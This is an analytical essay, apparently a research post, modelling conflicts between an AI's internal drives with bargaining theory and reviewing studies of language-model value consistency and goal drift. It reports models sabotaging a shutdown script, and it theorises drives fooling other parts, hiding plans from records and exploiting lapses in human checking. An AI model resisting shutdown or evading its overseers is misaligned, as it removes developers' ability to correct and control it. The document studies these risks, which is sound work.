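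The outcomes ranked in nearly the same order across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other contexts. In a related experiment on rankings of countries, changing the context significantly affected another model's choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in only 10%.

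Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much the models valued one outcome relative to another. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. If an AI divided a pool of resources between two aims in proportion to how much it valued them, a change of that size would move an even split to about 71-29. This would change how the AI uses its resources on a certain task, but would not by itself change which drive would win a fight. The models may also have been guessing what the user wanted, as a writer does when imitating a Reddit post. The researchers did not try to separate such guesses from changes in the models' own values.

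Some drives may turn resources into influence faster than others. If extra computing power lets the AI run more copies of itself on research, A governs more of what it does. B still depends on the attention of human judges, which computing power does not increase. Demski and Garrabrant call a design *robust to relative scale* if it does not rely on its parts being about equally powerful. One of their examples is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces imitations and another is trained to detect them. If either becomes too strong, training can fail because the contest no longer provides a useful signal. An arrangement between A and B could depend on a similar balance, and so work with 100 units but not with 300.

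Resources gained through growth can also go toward further training, or toward changes the AI makes to itself. Even narrow training may have broad effects. Betley and colleagues, whose examples of flawed code Graham and colleagues used, found that training a model on such code made it misaligned in many other areas. However, the effects depend on what else the training includes. Training on slanted economics answers made models contradict themselves more often, but adding an equal number of harmless examples removed this effect. To predict its own strength, a drive would therefore need to know a lot about the next round of training.

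Power could shift between drives several times in quick succession. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) includes a fictional story in which AIs edit and copy themselves, making hundreds or thousands of modifications an hour. At that speed, small shifts in power could add up to a large one before any drive had much time to benefit from its current share.

Overseers may also lose control. In the same story, people check an AI's work carefully at first, but stop after it has needed no correction for months or years, because checking is inefficient. When AIs begin to develop new AIs, people also lose control over the next generation's drives. The story is speculative, but it describes how an AI's success could upset a balance that overseers had maintained. B would be particularly vulnerable because it governs the AI when someone is judging the AI's work, so fewer checks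 would give it fewer chances to act.

Growth might just as easily favour B, for example if the AI used its new money to attract a large audience. If growth changed neither the situations the AI faces nor each drive's chances in them, it would not shift power, however large the pool became.

### Can a tendency foresee a fight?

The main objection to applying bargaining theory here is that drives are not agents. Thirst makes an animal look for water, but it does not predict that hunger will be stronger tomorrow or try to weaken it. If an AI's drives are like this, they cannot act on the expectation of a later fight, and a theory about governments will not explain the drives' behavior.

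Demski and Garrabrant concede part of this. They describe an agent in which one part forms beliefs and another chooses actions, using those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the part that chooses actions became much more capable, it might try to fool the other part into believing that the agent was doing well. They call this design "not particularly realistic" because it treats the two parts as separate agents with their own goals.

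Yet they think it is hard to prevent parts from working at cross purposes, and they call this task *subsystem alignment*. Conflict can arise when an agent has to divide a large task into smaller ones. A part that is only trying to make money, as a step towards saving the world, might suggest plans that would destroy the world to make even more money. Conflict can also arise when training searches a very large range of possible systems for one that performs well. The system it finds may itself plan towards a goal, possibly a proxy like the corner in the maze experiment.

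If training produced several planners of this kind inside one AI, bargaining theory would apply to them almost as it does to states. Each could foresee that its share would shrink and try to prevent it. But such planners would be hard for training to produce, because every drive would need its own ability to predict what the others will do and would have to survive alongside rivals competing for control of the same behaviour.

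The AI would be simpler if one planner made predictions for all the drives. When B is in control, the planner might predict that growth will lead the AI to devote more resources to research and fewer to approval. B only has to make the AI less inclined to choose actions with that predicted result, without making any predictions itself, much as a fear of heights can make someone avoid a path they have seen only on a map.

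Whether the AI favours growth then depends heavily on the standard by which it judges the predictions. Suppose growth would turn a 50-50 division of 100 units into a 270-30 division of 300. If only B's share counts when the AI decides, growth is a loss, because B drops from 50 units to 30. Now suppose the AI gives both drives equal weight when it decides, and both have logarithmic returns. Comparing the sums of the logarithms is the same as comparing the products of the shares, which are 50 × 50 = 2,500 without growth and 270 × 30 = 8,100 with it. The AI therefore favours growth, even though it expects to neglect B afterwards. It would reject growth only if it expected B's share of the larger pool to fall below about 3%.

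Drives could also be reflexes that respond to the current situation without using predictions, either their own or a planner's. Reflexes can get in each other's way and waste resources, but they don't respond to expected losses. The habit of accumulating resources in AI 2027 is such a reflex. Reflexes can sometimes resemble foresight. Birds fly south before winter without forecasting the weather, because evolution favoured birds that migrated. For an AI to acquire a similar reflex against growth, its training would have to include many occasions on which growth weakened a drive and blocking that growth earned a reward. This seems unlikely, because developers have little reason to reward an AI for turning down useful resources.

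So the argument works only if the drives can plan, or if they share a planner whose predictions the AI judges mainly by the aims of the drive currently in control.

### How consistent are the values of language models?

The argument applies only if an AI's choices vary in a pattern, so that it can predict which aims will guide it later. A model with fixed weights has no commitment problem, and a model whose choices varied at random would have no lasting drives with shares to lose.

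Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that large language models' preferences were fairly consistent. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and fitted a numerical value to each outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

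The researchers also found that larger models were more likely to value a situation by the outcomes it would probably lead to, as a planner has to. In another test, they offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum one month to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a curve in which a reward's value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then flattens out. Distant rewards therefore kept some of their value, as they do for a patient drive.

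In the experiment closest to the question of drives, Mazeika and colleagues included outcomes in which a model's preference between two things would be reversed in the future. Larger models were less willing to accept the reversal of strong preferences. This is some evidence that a model's present values can lead it to disfavor a predicted change in those values. But the models only stated preferences, and the researchers say the results do not indicate active resistance. The questions also concerned the model's values as a whole and did not set one drive against another.

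A more demanding test found less consistency. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. As a version becomes more attractive, a consistent model should never choose it less often. Across 16 model configurations, this held in only 59.5% of cases on average, although the models picked the better of two versions about 97% of the time when comparing them directly. Even a fall from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, but a model also passes if it makes the same choice for every version.

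The failure rate varied by topic. Among models that reasoned before answering, 89% of cases passed when the outcomes concerned life and species, but only 43% passed for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. If so, competing tendencies are most likely to appear where people disagree, which probably includes many questions about how to use power and resources.

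Reasoning might reduce such conflicts by letting all of a model's tendencies influence each choice. With reasoning switched on, the pass rates of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the test rose by 17 to 33 percentage points, but GLM-4.5's fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

These studies required the models to pick one of two options, which can make indifference look like inconsistency. When other researchers let GPT-4o answer neutrally in comparisons between the lives of people from different countries, it did so every time. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 open-ended questions with high stakes or clear answers, put each to a model 20 times, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. The model trained on flawed code averaged about 2.4. When asked whether it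 had goals that its developers had not intended, it claimed in one answer that it strove for as much power as possible, and in another that it broke rules only to make the world better.

The answers differed even though the question was the same, so they may not reflect conflicting drives. In a separate test, the researchers also changed how they framed each question, for example by promising the model a reward or threatening it. Where answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was among answers given under the same framing. An AI like this could not easily predict which of its tendencies would control it later. Trhlik and colleagues found differences between contexts that are closer to what the argument needs, because they followed a pattern. All five models, for instance, ranked countries of the Global South higher than usual when writing a video script and lower than usual when they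 had no task.

Long tasks may make an AI's behaviour harder to predict. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided the errors of several models into a systematic part, which recurs whenever a model repeats the task, and a random part. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their error. In some tests, larger models also had a larger random share. The researchers conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause accidents through erratic behaviour than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

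Graham and colleagues dispute the result about size. The measure that Hägele and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions gives the highest possible incoherence score to a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine, because all of its error is random. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125. Better models can therefore look more erratic because they make fewer systematic mistakes. On four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question differ, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest.

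The result about long tasks is better supported, because the researchers also found it when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. If it applies to drives, B could not rely on the AI to carry out a plan to protect B's share over thousands of steps. B would also find it harder to predict what A will do with the pool, although random behaviour that averages out would still leave A's expected power higher.

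### Conflicting aims and goal drift

Some experiments bring two aims into direct conflict. In one by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, which Graham and colleagues discuss, models were given a series of problems and told to allow a shutdown. They often sabotaged the shutdown script instead of letting it interrupt their work, as if a drive to finish tasks were stronger than a drive to obey. But when Rajamanoharan and Nanda told models clearly that the shutdown took priority, most of the resistance disappeared. The models may have interpreted an unclear instruction in different ways, so this behaviour is poor evidence of a struggle between drives.

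An agent's aims can also change during a task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents competing goals that called for mutually exclusive actions and tracked the agents over more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. All the agents tended to drift further from their original goal when they had to adapt over a long period and faced pressure to change. The researchers also looked for drift after an agent had pursued one goal as a means to another. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that an agent might come to mistake such a means for its main goal. If the means was gathering resources, this drift would make the agent more inclined to enlarge the pool.

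Measured preferences may be a poor guide to behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the outcomes a model ranks highly also motivate it on real tasks, and found that its stated preferences did not predict what it did. In earlier work they cite, preferences matched models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So a change in ranking between contexts may only be a change in what a model says, with no drive behind it that could take control of a pool.

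None of these studies shows one drive acting against another because it expects a later conflict. When an agent drifted from one goal to another, nothing in the results suggests that it had tried to protect the first goal beforehand. The models that weighed values differently in different contexts made each choice separately, without learning that a later task would change the weighting. The models that disliked having their preferences reversed had no opportunity to prevent it.

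This does not rule such behaviour out, since a drive might wait for a rare opportunity before acting. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the limits of testing with a program that ought to print only 1s, but might print a 0 after a very long time. An observer who cannot understand the code of a randomly chosen program would have to watch it for a time that grows faster than any computable function of its length to be completely certain that it will never print a 0. This is a worst case, and reading the code would make the task much easier. For language models, the equivalent of reading the code would be finding out whether predictions about the AI's later choices affect what it does now, and whose aims it uses to judge them.

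## When would a drive block growth of the pool?

Growth makes a drive worse off if its share of the pool shrinks by a larger factor than the pool grows. If the pool doubles from 1 to 2 and drive B's share falls from 50% to 30%, B gains, going from 0.5 to 0.6. If its share falls to 20%, B drops to 0.4. A drive that can foresee such a loss, or that steers a planner that can, has a reason to stop the AI from growing the pool.

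### A two-stage model

The following model is only an illustration and does not come from the literature. Each year an AI has a pool of computing time, which its two drives, A and B, use up within the year. This year's pool is worth 1. Next year's will be worth G if the AI grows the pool, and 1 if it doesn't. Growth takes no resources, but it raises A's power from p to p + Δ. In both years the drives settle instead of fighting and split equally what a fight would have destroyed. They value a unit next year as much as a unit now. B can veto growth.

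B's share of the pool before growth is

s = (1 − p)(1 − d) + d/2

The first part is what B could expect from a fight, and the second is half of the saved cost. After growth, B's share is

s′ = s − Δ(1 − d)

Without any compensation, B blocks growth if Gs′ is less than s, which is the same as

G < s / [s − Δ(1 − d)]

Suppose the drives are equally strong now, so p is 0.5, and a fight would destroy a tenth of the pool. B's share is then 0.50. If growth shifts power toward A by 0.3, B's share falls to 0.23, so B blocks growth unless the pool becomes at least 2.2 times as large. The threshold is about 1.2 for a shift of 0.1 and about 3.6 for a shift of 0.4. If growth made A certain to win a fight, B would get only half of the tenth saved by not fighting, or 0.05, and the pool would have to become ten times as large.

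B is less likely to block growth when fights are more destructive, because its share then depends less on power. If a fight would destroy three-tenths of the pool instead of one-tenth, a power shift of 0.3 reduces B's share only to 0.29, and the threshold falls from 2.2 to 1.7.

B cares only about how much computing time it gets, yet it can behave as if it resented A's gains. In a similar debate in political science, neoliberal institutionalists assume that states focus mainly on their own gains, and they are fairly optimistic about cooperation. Structural realists assume that states care a great deal about who gains more, and they expect more conflict. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to argue that the two schools need not disagree about what states want, because states with the same preferences can show more or less concern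 for relative gains depending on the constraints they face.

The two-stage model has the same feature. B accepts any growth that does not shift power, but rejects a doubling of the pool if it shifts power by 0.3. B's preferences are the same in both cases, so making B less "envious" of A would not change its decisions.

Economists have found a similar effect in trade. *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models two countries that divide their resources between consumption now, future production and preparation for a possible conflict. Trade today changes the later balance of power, which can make trade unappealing to one country.

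### Paying the declining drive in advance

A veto wastes an opportunity, so A has a reason to compensate B for consenting. If the pool doubles in the example with equal drives, B gets 0.46 next year instead of 0.50, while A's amount rises from 0.50 to 1.54. A can offset B's loss by giving it 0.04 units of this year's computing time in exchange for its consent. B might hold out for more, since A gains 1.04 and has 0.50 to offer, but both drives do better with a transfer between 0.04 and 0.50 than with no deal.

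A's transfer of computing time to B and the growth of the pool have to happen together. If A handed over the time first, B could use it and then veto growth anyway. If the AI grew the pool first, A would have no reason to hand over the time. The drives could solve this by making the transfer at the moment when the AI signs an irrevocable contract for more hardware, or by splitting both the transfer and the growth into small steps.

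Compensation fails when A is too poor to pay. Suppose A's power is only 0.1 now, but growth would raise it to 0.9. B's share would fall from 0.86 to 0.14, and A has only 0.14 to offer this year. B therefore blocks growth unless

0.14G + 0.14 ≥ 0.86

which means that G must be at least about 5.1. If the pool would grow fivefold, B would lose 0.16 and A could pay only 0.14. A would gain 4.16 units from growth, and the deal would still fail because A is 0.02 units short.

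In this model, compensation can fail only if B would lose more than A's whole present share. B can never lose more than its own present share, so this requires B to have more than half of the pool now. When A starts out very weak, a moderate shift in power can be enough. If A's power rose from 0.1 to 0.4, B's share would fall from 0.86 to 0.59, and B would block any growth of less than about 22% even if A offered everything it had. A might start out this weak if judges' approval governs nearly everything a new AI does. Growth could then strengthen A by letting the AI run thousands of copies on unsupervised research.

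However, compensation may be harder than in the model, which has only one later year. Suppose instead that B's loss recurs every year, and that the drives value each year 0.95 times as much as the one before. In the example with equal drives, losing 0.04 units every year from next year on is as bad for B as losing 0.76 units now. A has only 0.50 units this year, so it can't compensate B for a doubling of the pool. Compensating B in advance lowers the threshold for G only from about 2.2 to 2.1.

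### Why paying later does not help

In the example with a weak A, growth would make A rich, so A might promise B half of the pool after it grows fivefold. But B has no reason to rely on this promise, because A could demand a new division once its power had risen.

A small part of the promise might be credible, because a fight would still destroy a tenth of the pool, and A would rather let B have everything saved by avoiding one than fight. B would then get 0.19 of the larger pool instead of 0.14, and with A's payment in advance it would accept growth if G were at least about 3.8. If B got more than 0.19, A would have less than it could expect from fighting.

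Powell's paper on the inefficient use of power describes the same difficulty in a model of coups by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson. A poor majority governs, and the rich can threaten a coup only in bad times. Because the poor cannot set taxes below zero, preventing a coup may take a promise of low taxes for several periods, which the poor have every reason to break once normal times return. The rich therefore stage a coup while they can. Like the rich's power to threaten a coup, B's veto is temporary if growth removes B's ability to enforce the deal.

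### Borrowing to pay now

A is like a person with excellent prospects and no cash. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang ask in *War with Sovereign Debt* whether a rising state could solve this problem by borrowing. In their example, two states share resources worth 1 each year, a war costs half a year's resources, and the rising state will have an even chance of winning after the shift in power. With a discount factor of 0.95, that state could then secure resources worth about nine years' output. Models that let it offer only the current year's output leave out most of what it could pay.

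In the model, the rising state sells bonds to outside lenders and uses the money to pay the declining state not to attack. This prevents some wars that would happen without credit. It also creates a smaller form of waste, because the money goes to keeping the peace instead of to productive uses.

In the two-stage model, credit can greatly reduce how much the pool must grow before the drives can agree to growth. Suppose again that A is weak, and that an outside company rents the AI computing time now in return for 10% more next year. The AI repays this from next year's pool before the drives divide the rest. If the pool doubles, the AI can borrow 0.52 units and give them to B along with all of this year's pool. Next year it repays 0.57 units, and B gets 14% of what remains. B then has 1.72 units over the two years, the same as if it had blocked growth, while A has 1.23 instead of 0.28. With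 this loan available, the drives can agree on growth once G reaches about 1.07, rather than 5.1.

The lender must expect to get its money back, even though growth may fail. Krainin and colleagues assume that power shifts only with some probability, and that a state that borrowed heavily can repay only if the shift happens. If this probability is ρ and lenders can earn interest r elsewhere, a borrower has to promise (1 + r)/ρ units for each unit it receives. With 5% interest and a one-in-four chance of the shift, it must promise 4.2 units per unit. Lenders may refuse if the borrower could not repay that much even after the shift.

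Improbable but extreme shifts are therefore more dangerous than likely, moderate ones with the same average effect. Krainin and colleagues suggest that borrowing is less likely to prevent a war over a nuclear weapons programme, which may well fail in any given year, than one over purchases of conventional weapons. Similarly, borrowing might be less likely to prevent conflict among an AI's drives over a risky attempt to build a far more capable successor than over buying more hardware of a familiar kind.

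Any loan also has to come from outside the contest. Suppose a third drive, C, has spare computing time and lends it to A. C cannot make A return the time once A is strong, for the same reason that B could not make A keep a promise. Krainin and colleagues prove a related result for networks of countries that could go to war with one another. Even if these countries can lend to each other, war breaks out for some values of the discount factor, the cost of war and the shifts in power.

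An outside lender is in a better position if it can cut off service or go to court no matter which drive controls the AI. But Krainin and colleagues assume that a state repays whenever it can, which they call a stark simplification and justify by the state's need to borrow again. An AI that expects to become powerful enough to do without its suppliers would have less reason to repay, and a supplier who recognised this would not lend. Most AIs also need approval from the people who run them before they can borrow, and those people would want to know what the loan was for.

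### Rulers who block development

Governments have sometimes blocked economic growth for the same reason that B would. The governments of Russia and Austria-Hungary long resisted industrialisation, including railways, even though new technology would have given them more to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that they resisted because economic change could remove them from power.

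In their model, a ruler can adopt a technology that multiplies output by α at no cost. Citizens may then replace the ruler. The cost of doing so varies by chance, but it tends to be lower after a new technology arrives, because change upsets the arrangements that kept the ruler secure. A ruler who refuses the technology is harder to remove, but the citizens also have more reason to try, since any new ruler would adopt it. The ruler's chance of staying in power is

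½ + μ after adopting the technology

½ + γμ − (α − 1) after refusing it

as long as these are between 0 and 1. Here μ measures how entrenched the ruler is, and γ, which is at least 1, measures how much of this security a new technology removes. The ruler adopts it if α times the first probability is at least as large as the second.

Suppose that α is 1.1, μ is 0.2 and γ is 2. The ruler survives with probability 0.7 after adopting the technology and 0.8 after refusing it. The ruler refuses because 1.1 × 0.7 is 0.77, which is less than 0.8. With a μ of 0.05, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.5, so the ruler adopts the technology, because refusing would make the ruler both less safe and poorer. With a μ of 0.5, the ruler survives for certain in both cases and adopts the technology for the extra revenue. Only rulers with an intermediate degree of security block growth. If the technology raised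 output by 30% instead of 10%, even the ruler with a μ of 0.2 would adopt it.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this pattern to interpret nineteenth-century history. British landowners were secure enough to accept industrialisation, even though it reduced the value of their land. In Russia and Austria-Hungary, monarchs and aristocrats controlled politics but feared losing that control. By one estimate, industrial output per person rose about sevenfold in Britain between 1800 and 1913, but only about threefold in Russia. These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for its finer predictions because they are few and the countries differed in many other ways.

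A group may resist growth because it would lose income or because it would lose power, and the British case helps separate these reasons. A new technology may reduce a group's income, as it did the landowners', without reducing its power. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that such a group can use its power to claim part of the gains, so it has less reason to resist than a group that will lose power. Likewise, if growth makes B's skills less useful but leaves its power unchanged, B can still demand its share of a larger pool.

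Outside threats can also make rulers accept change. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that Russia's defeat in the Crimean War did so because falling behind had left the country open to attack. An AI may face a similar threat if its developers would replace it with a better system. In the first example of the two-stage model, B blocks growth when G is below 2.2. Now suppose an AI that does not grow has a 50% chance of being replaced before next year, and that neither drive gets anything if it is replaced. Blocking growth then gives B only 0.25 units on average, so B accepts growth whenever G is above about 1.1. Competition between AI developers could therefore make drives less likely to block growth, even when they expect to lose influence.

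### Spending the pool before losing control

A declining drive might also run the pool down while it still controls the AI. Two papers about government debt explain why this could be attractive.

*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) models two parties that alternate in office and want to spend public money on different things. Whoever governs can borrow, and the next government must repay. Repayment requires higher taxes, which distort the economy, and leaves less to spend on public goods. The party in office always cares about the taxes, but it cares about the lost spending only if it will still be in office to choose what to buy. The less likely it is to win re-election, the more it borrows. A government certain to stay in power would not borrow in this model. Stronger disagreement between the parties also leads to more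 debt.

Drives that take turns controlling an AI would have a similar incentive. Suppose that the pool is worth 1 both this year and next, and that B controls the AI now and will do so next year with probability P. Only the drive in control benefits from spending, and each extra unit helps it less than the one before. If B has logarithmic returns and can spend part of next year's pool in advance without interest, it chooses the amount b that maximises

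ln(1 + b) + P ln(1 − b)

B's best choice is to bring forward a fraction b = (1 − P)/(1 + P) of next year's pool, where P is its chance of staying in control. If B is certain to stay in control, it brings nothing forward. If it has an even chance, it uses a third of next year's pool this year, and if its chance is one in five, it uses two-thirds. When B brings resources forward, the AI wastes some of them by doing too much of something this year and too little next year, even though neither drive has fought the other or blocked growth.

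Drives can disagree about how much to spend as well as what to buy. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a conservative government that wants little public spending and knows that its successor will want more. By leaving debt, it can make its successor spend less than the successor would like. If the conservative government is more stubborn than its successor, as the paper defines stubbornness, it borrows more than it would if it were staying in power. A drive that favours restraint might similarly exhaust an AI's budget to keep a rival from using it, and an observer who judged the drive by its spending would misread its aim.

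The results in both papers depend on later governments repaying what earlier ones borrowed, which Alesina and Tabellini assume explicitly. If A could cancel B's contracts and refuse to pay for them, B would find it hard to spend next year's pool in advance, but B could still use up the AI's existing reserves.

A drive can also accept worse results to make its choices hard to reverse. Powell describes a model by de Figueiredo in which two political parties alternate in power and can each overturn the other's policies. Suppose a party gets 1 in a period when only its own policy is in place, 0.7 when both policies are, and 0 when only its rival's is. If each party governs half the time and always overturns the other's policy, each averages 0.5, so both would rather leave the other's policies alone and get 0.7. But a party that governs nine-tenths of the time averages 0.9 by overturning its rival's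 policies, and the rival has few chances to retaliate. The weaker party therefore does better to protect its policy with legal procedures when it is in office, even if these make the policy less effective.

By the same reasoning, a drive that rarely controls an AI is the most likely to accept a loss to lock in its share. If it can lock in its share, or spend the gains from growth before it loses control, it has less reason to block growth.

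### When another drive can start the growth

B can block growth only if the AI cannot grow the pool without B's cooperation. This is always true on a committee where every member has a permanent veto. Blocking is harder when control passes from one drive to another. Suppose five chances to grow the pool arise, each equally likely to fall under A's control or B's, and the pool grows if A controls at least one of them. B then blocks growth only if it controls all five, which has a probability of about 3%.

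B might instead deter A by threatening to fight. Debs and Monteiro argued in 2014 that most large and rapid shifts in power between states result from decisions to arm rather than from unplanned economic growth. If a rival can see such a decision in time, the threat of preventive war can persuade a state not to arm, which avoids both the shift in power and the war. But if states can arm in secret, a state may hope to finish a weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone, even if the state is not arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrated this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

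Drives that share a planner might see each other's intentions clearly, since A cannot carry out a long plan for growth without the planner's predictions. If each drive has its own predictions, or if A can leave its plans out of the AI's records, B may have to act on suspicion. B might then oppose purchases of computing time that would not have changed the balance between them.

However, growth differs from an arms programme because the winner of a fight might still be able to grow the pool. Suppose again that the drives are equally strong and that the pool could double. A fight now would destroy a tenth of the pool in both years. If it also ended any chance of growth, A could expect 0.90 units over the two years from a fight, compared with 1.00 from peace without growth, so B's threat would deter A. But if the winner could still double the pool, a fight would be worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35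 units to A, and A would rather provoke a fight than give up growth.

The same figure applies to B, which also gets only 1.00 by blocking growth. So if B can fight now and then grow the pool alone, it may prefer that to blocking. Blocking is B's best response only when B can stop growth but cannot seize lasting control, or when a fight would destroy far more than a tenth of the pool. For example, B might govern the AI whenever developers ask whether to expand it, but be unable to influence the AI's training or its successors.

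## When would a drive fight before the pool grows?

Drive B may be unable to stop the pool from growing. Drive A may control the AI when an opportunity to expand the pool comes up, or the developers may give the AI more computing time. If growth will shift power to A, B can either accept A's current offer and a weaker position later, or fight while its chances of winning are still good.

### The condition for an early fight

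In the two-stage model, the pool is worth 1 this year and G next year, and growth raises A's power from p to p + Δ. Suppose now that B has no veto. A fight this year would destroy a fraction d of the pool in both years, and the winner would control the rest, including the growth. By fighting now, B can expect

(1 − p)(1 − d)(1 + G)

To prevent this, A can hand over this year's whole pool, which is worth 1. Next year A will be able to secure (p + Δ)(1 − d)G by fighting, so the best credible peace is worth

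1 + G[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]

to B. Fighting is worth more than this if

G[Δ(1 − d) − d] > p + d(1 − p)

The left side is the extra amount B can expect from next year's pool if it fights now. The right side is what B gives up this year by fighting instead of taking everything A can offer.

Suppose the drives are equally strong, growth shifts power toward A by 0.3, and a fight destroys a tenth of the pool. B then fights if the pool grows by a factor G of more than about 3.2. If the pool doubles, B can expect 1.35 units from a fight and up to 1.56 from peace, so A can offer B enough to prevent a fight. If the pool grows tenfold, B can expect 4.95 units from a fight and at most 3.80 from peace. A can't make up the difference because it has only one unit to offer today, even though growth makes its future share much larger.

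If Δ(1 − d) is no larger than d, the left side is zero or negative, and no amount of growth causes an early fight. The same limit applies to patient drives sharing a pool of constant size, because growth and patience both give the future more weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, all later periods together are worth nine times the present one, so that much patience has the same effect as a G of 9. When a fight destroys a tenth of the pool and the drives start out equal, a doubling of the pool leads to a fight only if power shifts by more than 0.42. This threshold is 0.23 for a fivefold increase and 0.17 for a tenfold increase, and it never falls below 0.11 however much the pool grows.

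A drive that dominates the AI today is the most likely to fight early. With the same shift of 0.3, B fights once G passes about 1.1 if A's power starts at 0.1, but only once G passes about 4.3 if A's power starts at 0.7. A dominant B would win most of this year's pool in a fight, so A's offer of the whole pool adds little to what B could get by fighting.

These thresholds assume that next year A concedes everything it could not win by fighting. If the drives instead split the savings from peace equally, as in the earlier examples with a veto, equal drives fight when G is above 2.5 rather than 3.2.

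A fight is more likely when one drive's power grows suddenly than when it grows gradually. Suppose drives A and B share a pool worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive years, and a fight destroys a tenth of the pool in that year and every later one. If A's power jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 after the first year, B can expect 6.75 units from fighting at once and at most 4.92 from peace. If A's power rises by 0.1 each year instead, A could give B 1, 2, 2 and 2 units over the four years, and neither drive would do better by fighting in any year. A can give B this much because the pool grows while B is still strong enough to hold A to the deal.

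A might also push for projects that shrink the pool. Powell points out in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that a ruling faction may invest in "white elephants", which lose money but strengthen its hold on power. In the example with equal drives, a project that shrank next year's pool by a tenth but shifted power by 0.3 would raise A's amount for that year from 0.50 to 0.69. B would therefore have to watch for anything that shifts power, whether or not it makes the pool larger.

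### If a fight will happen anyway

In the cases considered so far, the drives would avoid fighting if they could find a credible division. But some drives may be unable to bargain at all. B may have nothing to offer that A's behaviour responds to, or striking first may give such an advantage that no division is stable. The drives would then fight eventually, and only the timing would remain open.

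Whether a drive would fight early depends on what the fight would damage. Retraining that weakens the AI's skills might reduce the pool's value for years. Other fights destroy only part of what exists at the time, for example if each drive rushes to commit the AI's savings before the other can. Those fights destroy less while the AI is poor.

Suppose a fight destroys a fraction d of the current year's pool and nothing else. If the drives fight next year, the two years together yield

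1 + (1 − d)G

If they fight this year, the AI loses only d units now. Let q be the probability that its prospects survive the fight, so that next year's pool is still worth G. Otherwise next year's pool is worth nothing, perhaps because the developers have shut the AI down. The expected total is then

(1 − d) + qG

Fighting early wastes less than fighting after the pool grows if q, the chance that the pool still grows after an early fight, is greater than 1 − d + d/G. Here d is the share of the pool a fight destroys and G is the factor by which the pool grows. If d is 0.3 and the pool grows tenfold, q has to be above 0.73. Starting from 1 unit, a fight next year would leave 8 units over the two years, while a fight this year would leave 10.7 if growth were certain to follow. If d is 0.1, q has to be above 0.91, because a later fight would destroy less and avoiding it saves less.

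This proviso matters for an AI because fighting among its drives could ruin its prospects. An AI usually has the fewest resources when its developers are watching it most closely. If its drives fight then, the developers may see unfinished work or money spent on contradictory plans, and retrain or replace the AI. So q may be lowest when a fight would destroy the least.

B may still prefer to fight early even when this wastes more overall than waiting. Suppose A's power will rise from 0.5 to 0.8, with d at 0.3 and G at 10. If the drives share this year's pool equally and fight next year, B can expect 1.9 units. B does better by fighting now if q is above 0.31, but fighting now wastes more overall if q is below 0.73. A prefers to wait even if q is 1, because it expects 6.1 units from waiting and 5.35 from fighting now.

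The chance of ruin also affects drives that can bargain. In the earlier example with a tenfold increase in the pool, B preferred a fight worth 4.95 units to a peace worth 3.80. If the probability that the AI's prospects would survive a fight were below about 0.74, B would choose peace. Below about 0.62, B would choose peace no matter how much the pool was going to grow. B could therefore have good reason to expect neglect from A and still not fight, because a fight would put the growth at risk.

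### Ending the cost of defence

Even equal drives may fight so that they no longer have to guard against each other. *Conflict Without Misperception or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) argues that a long future can make cooperation harder, although it is commonly assumed to help because anyone who cheats can expect punishment later. In the paper's model, two sides can agree on how to divide what they have now, but cannot make a binding agreement to disarm. A victory now improves the winner's position in every later period, so the more the two sides care about the future, the more they have to gain from fighting.

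Drives might defend themselves by having the AI keep duplicate records or hold back reserves that no rival can commit. Suppose again that each of two equal drives uses 6% of every year's pool for defence, but that a fight would destroy 30% of this year's pool and do no later damage. If the pool stays at one unit a year and there is only one more year, a fight destroys 0.30 units and saves 0.12 units of defence, so both drives prefer peace. With three more years, it saves 0.36 units, so both prefer to fight.

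Growth, like a longer future, makes fighting more worthwhile if defence uses more resources as the pool grows. If there is only one later year and its pool is G times the size of this year's, fighting now saves 0.12G in defence, which is more than the 0.30 lost in the fight if G is above 2.5. But if the fight also destroyed 30% of next year's pool, no amount of growth would make it worthwhile, because guarding that pool uses only 12% of it.

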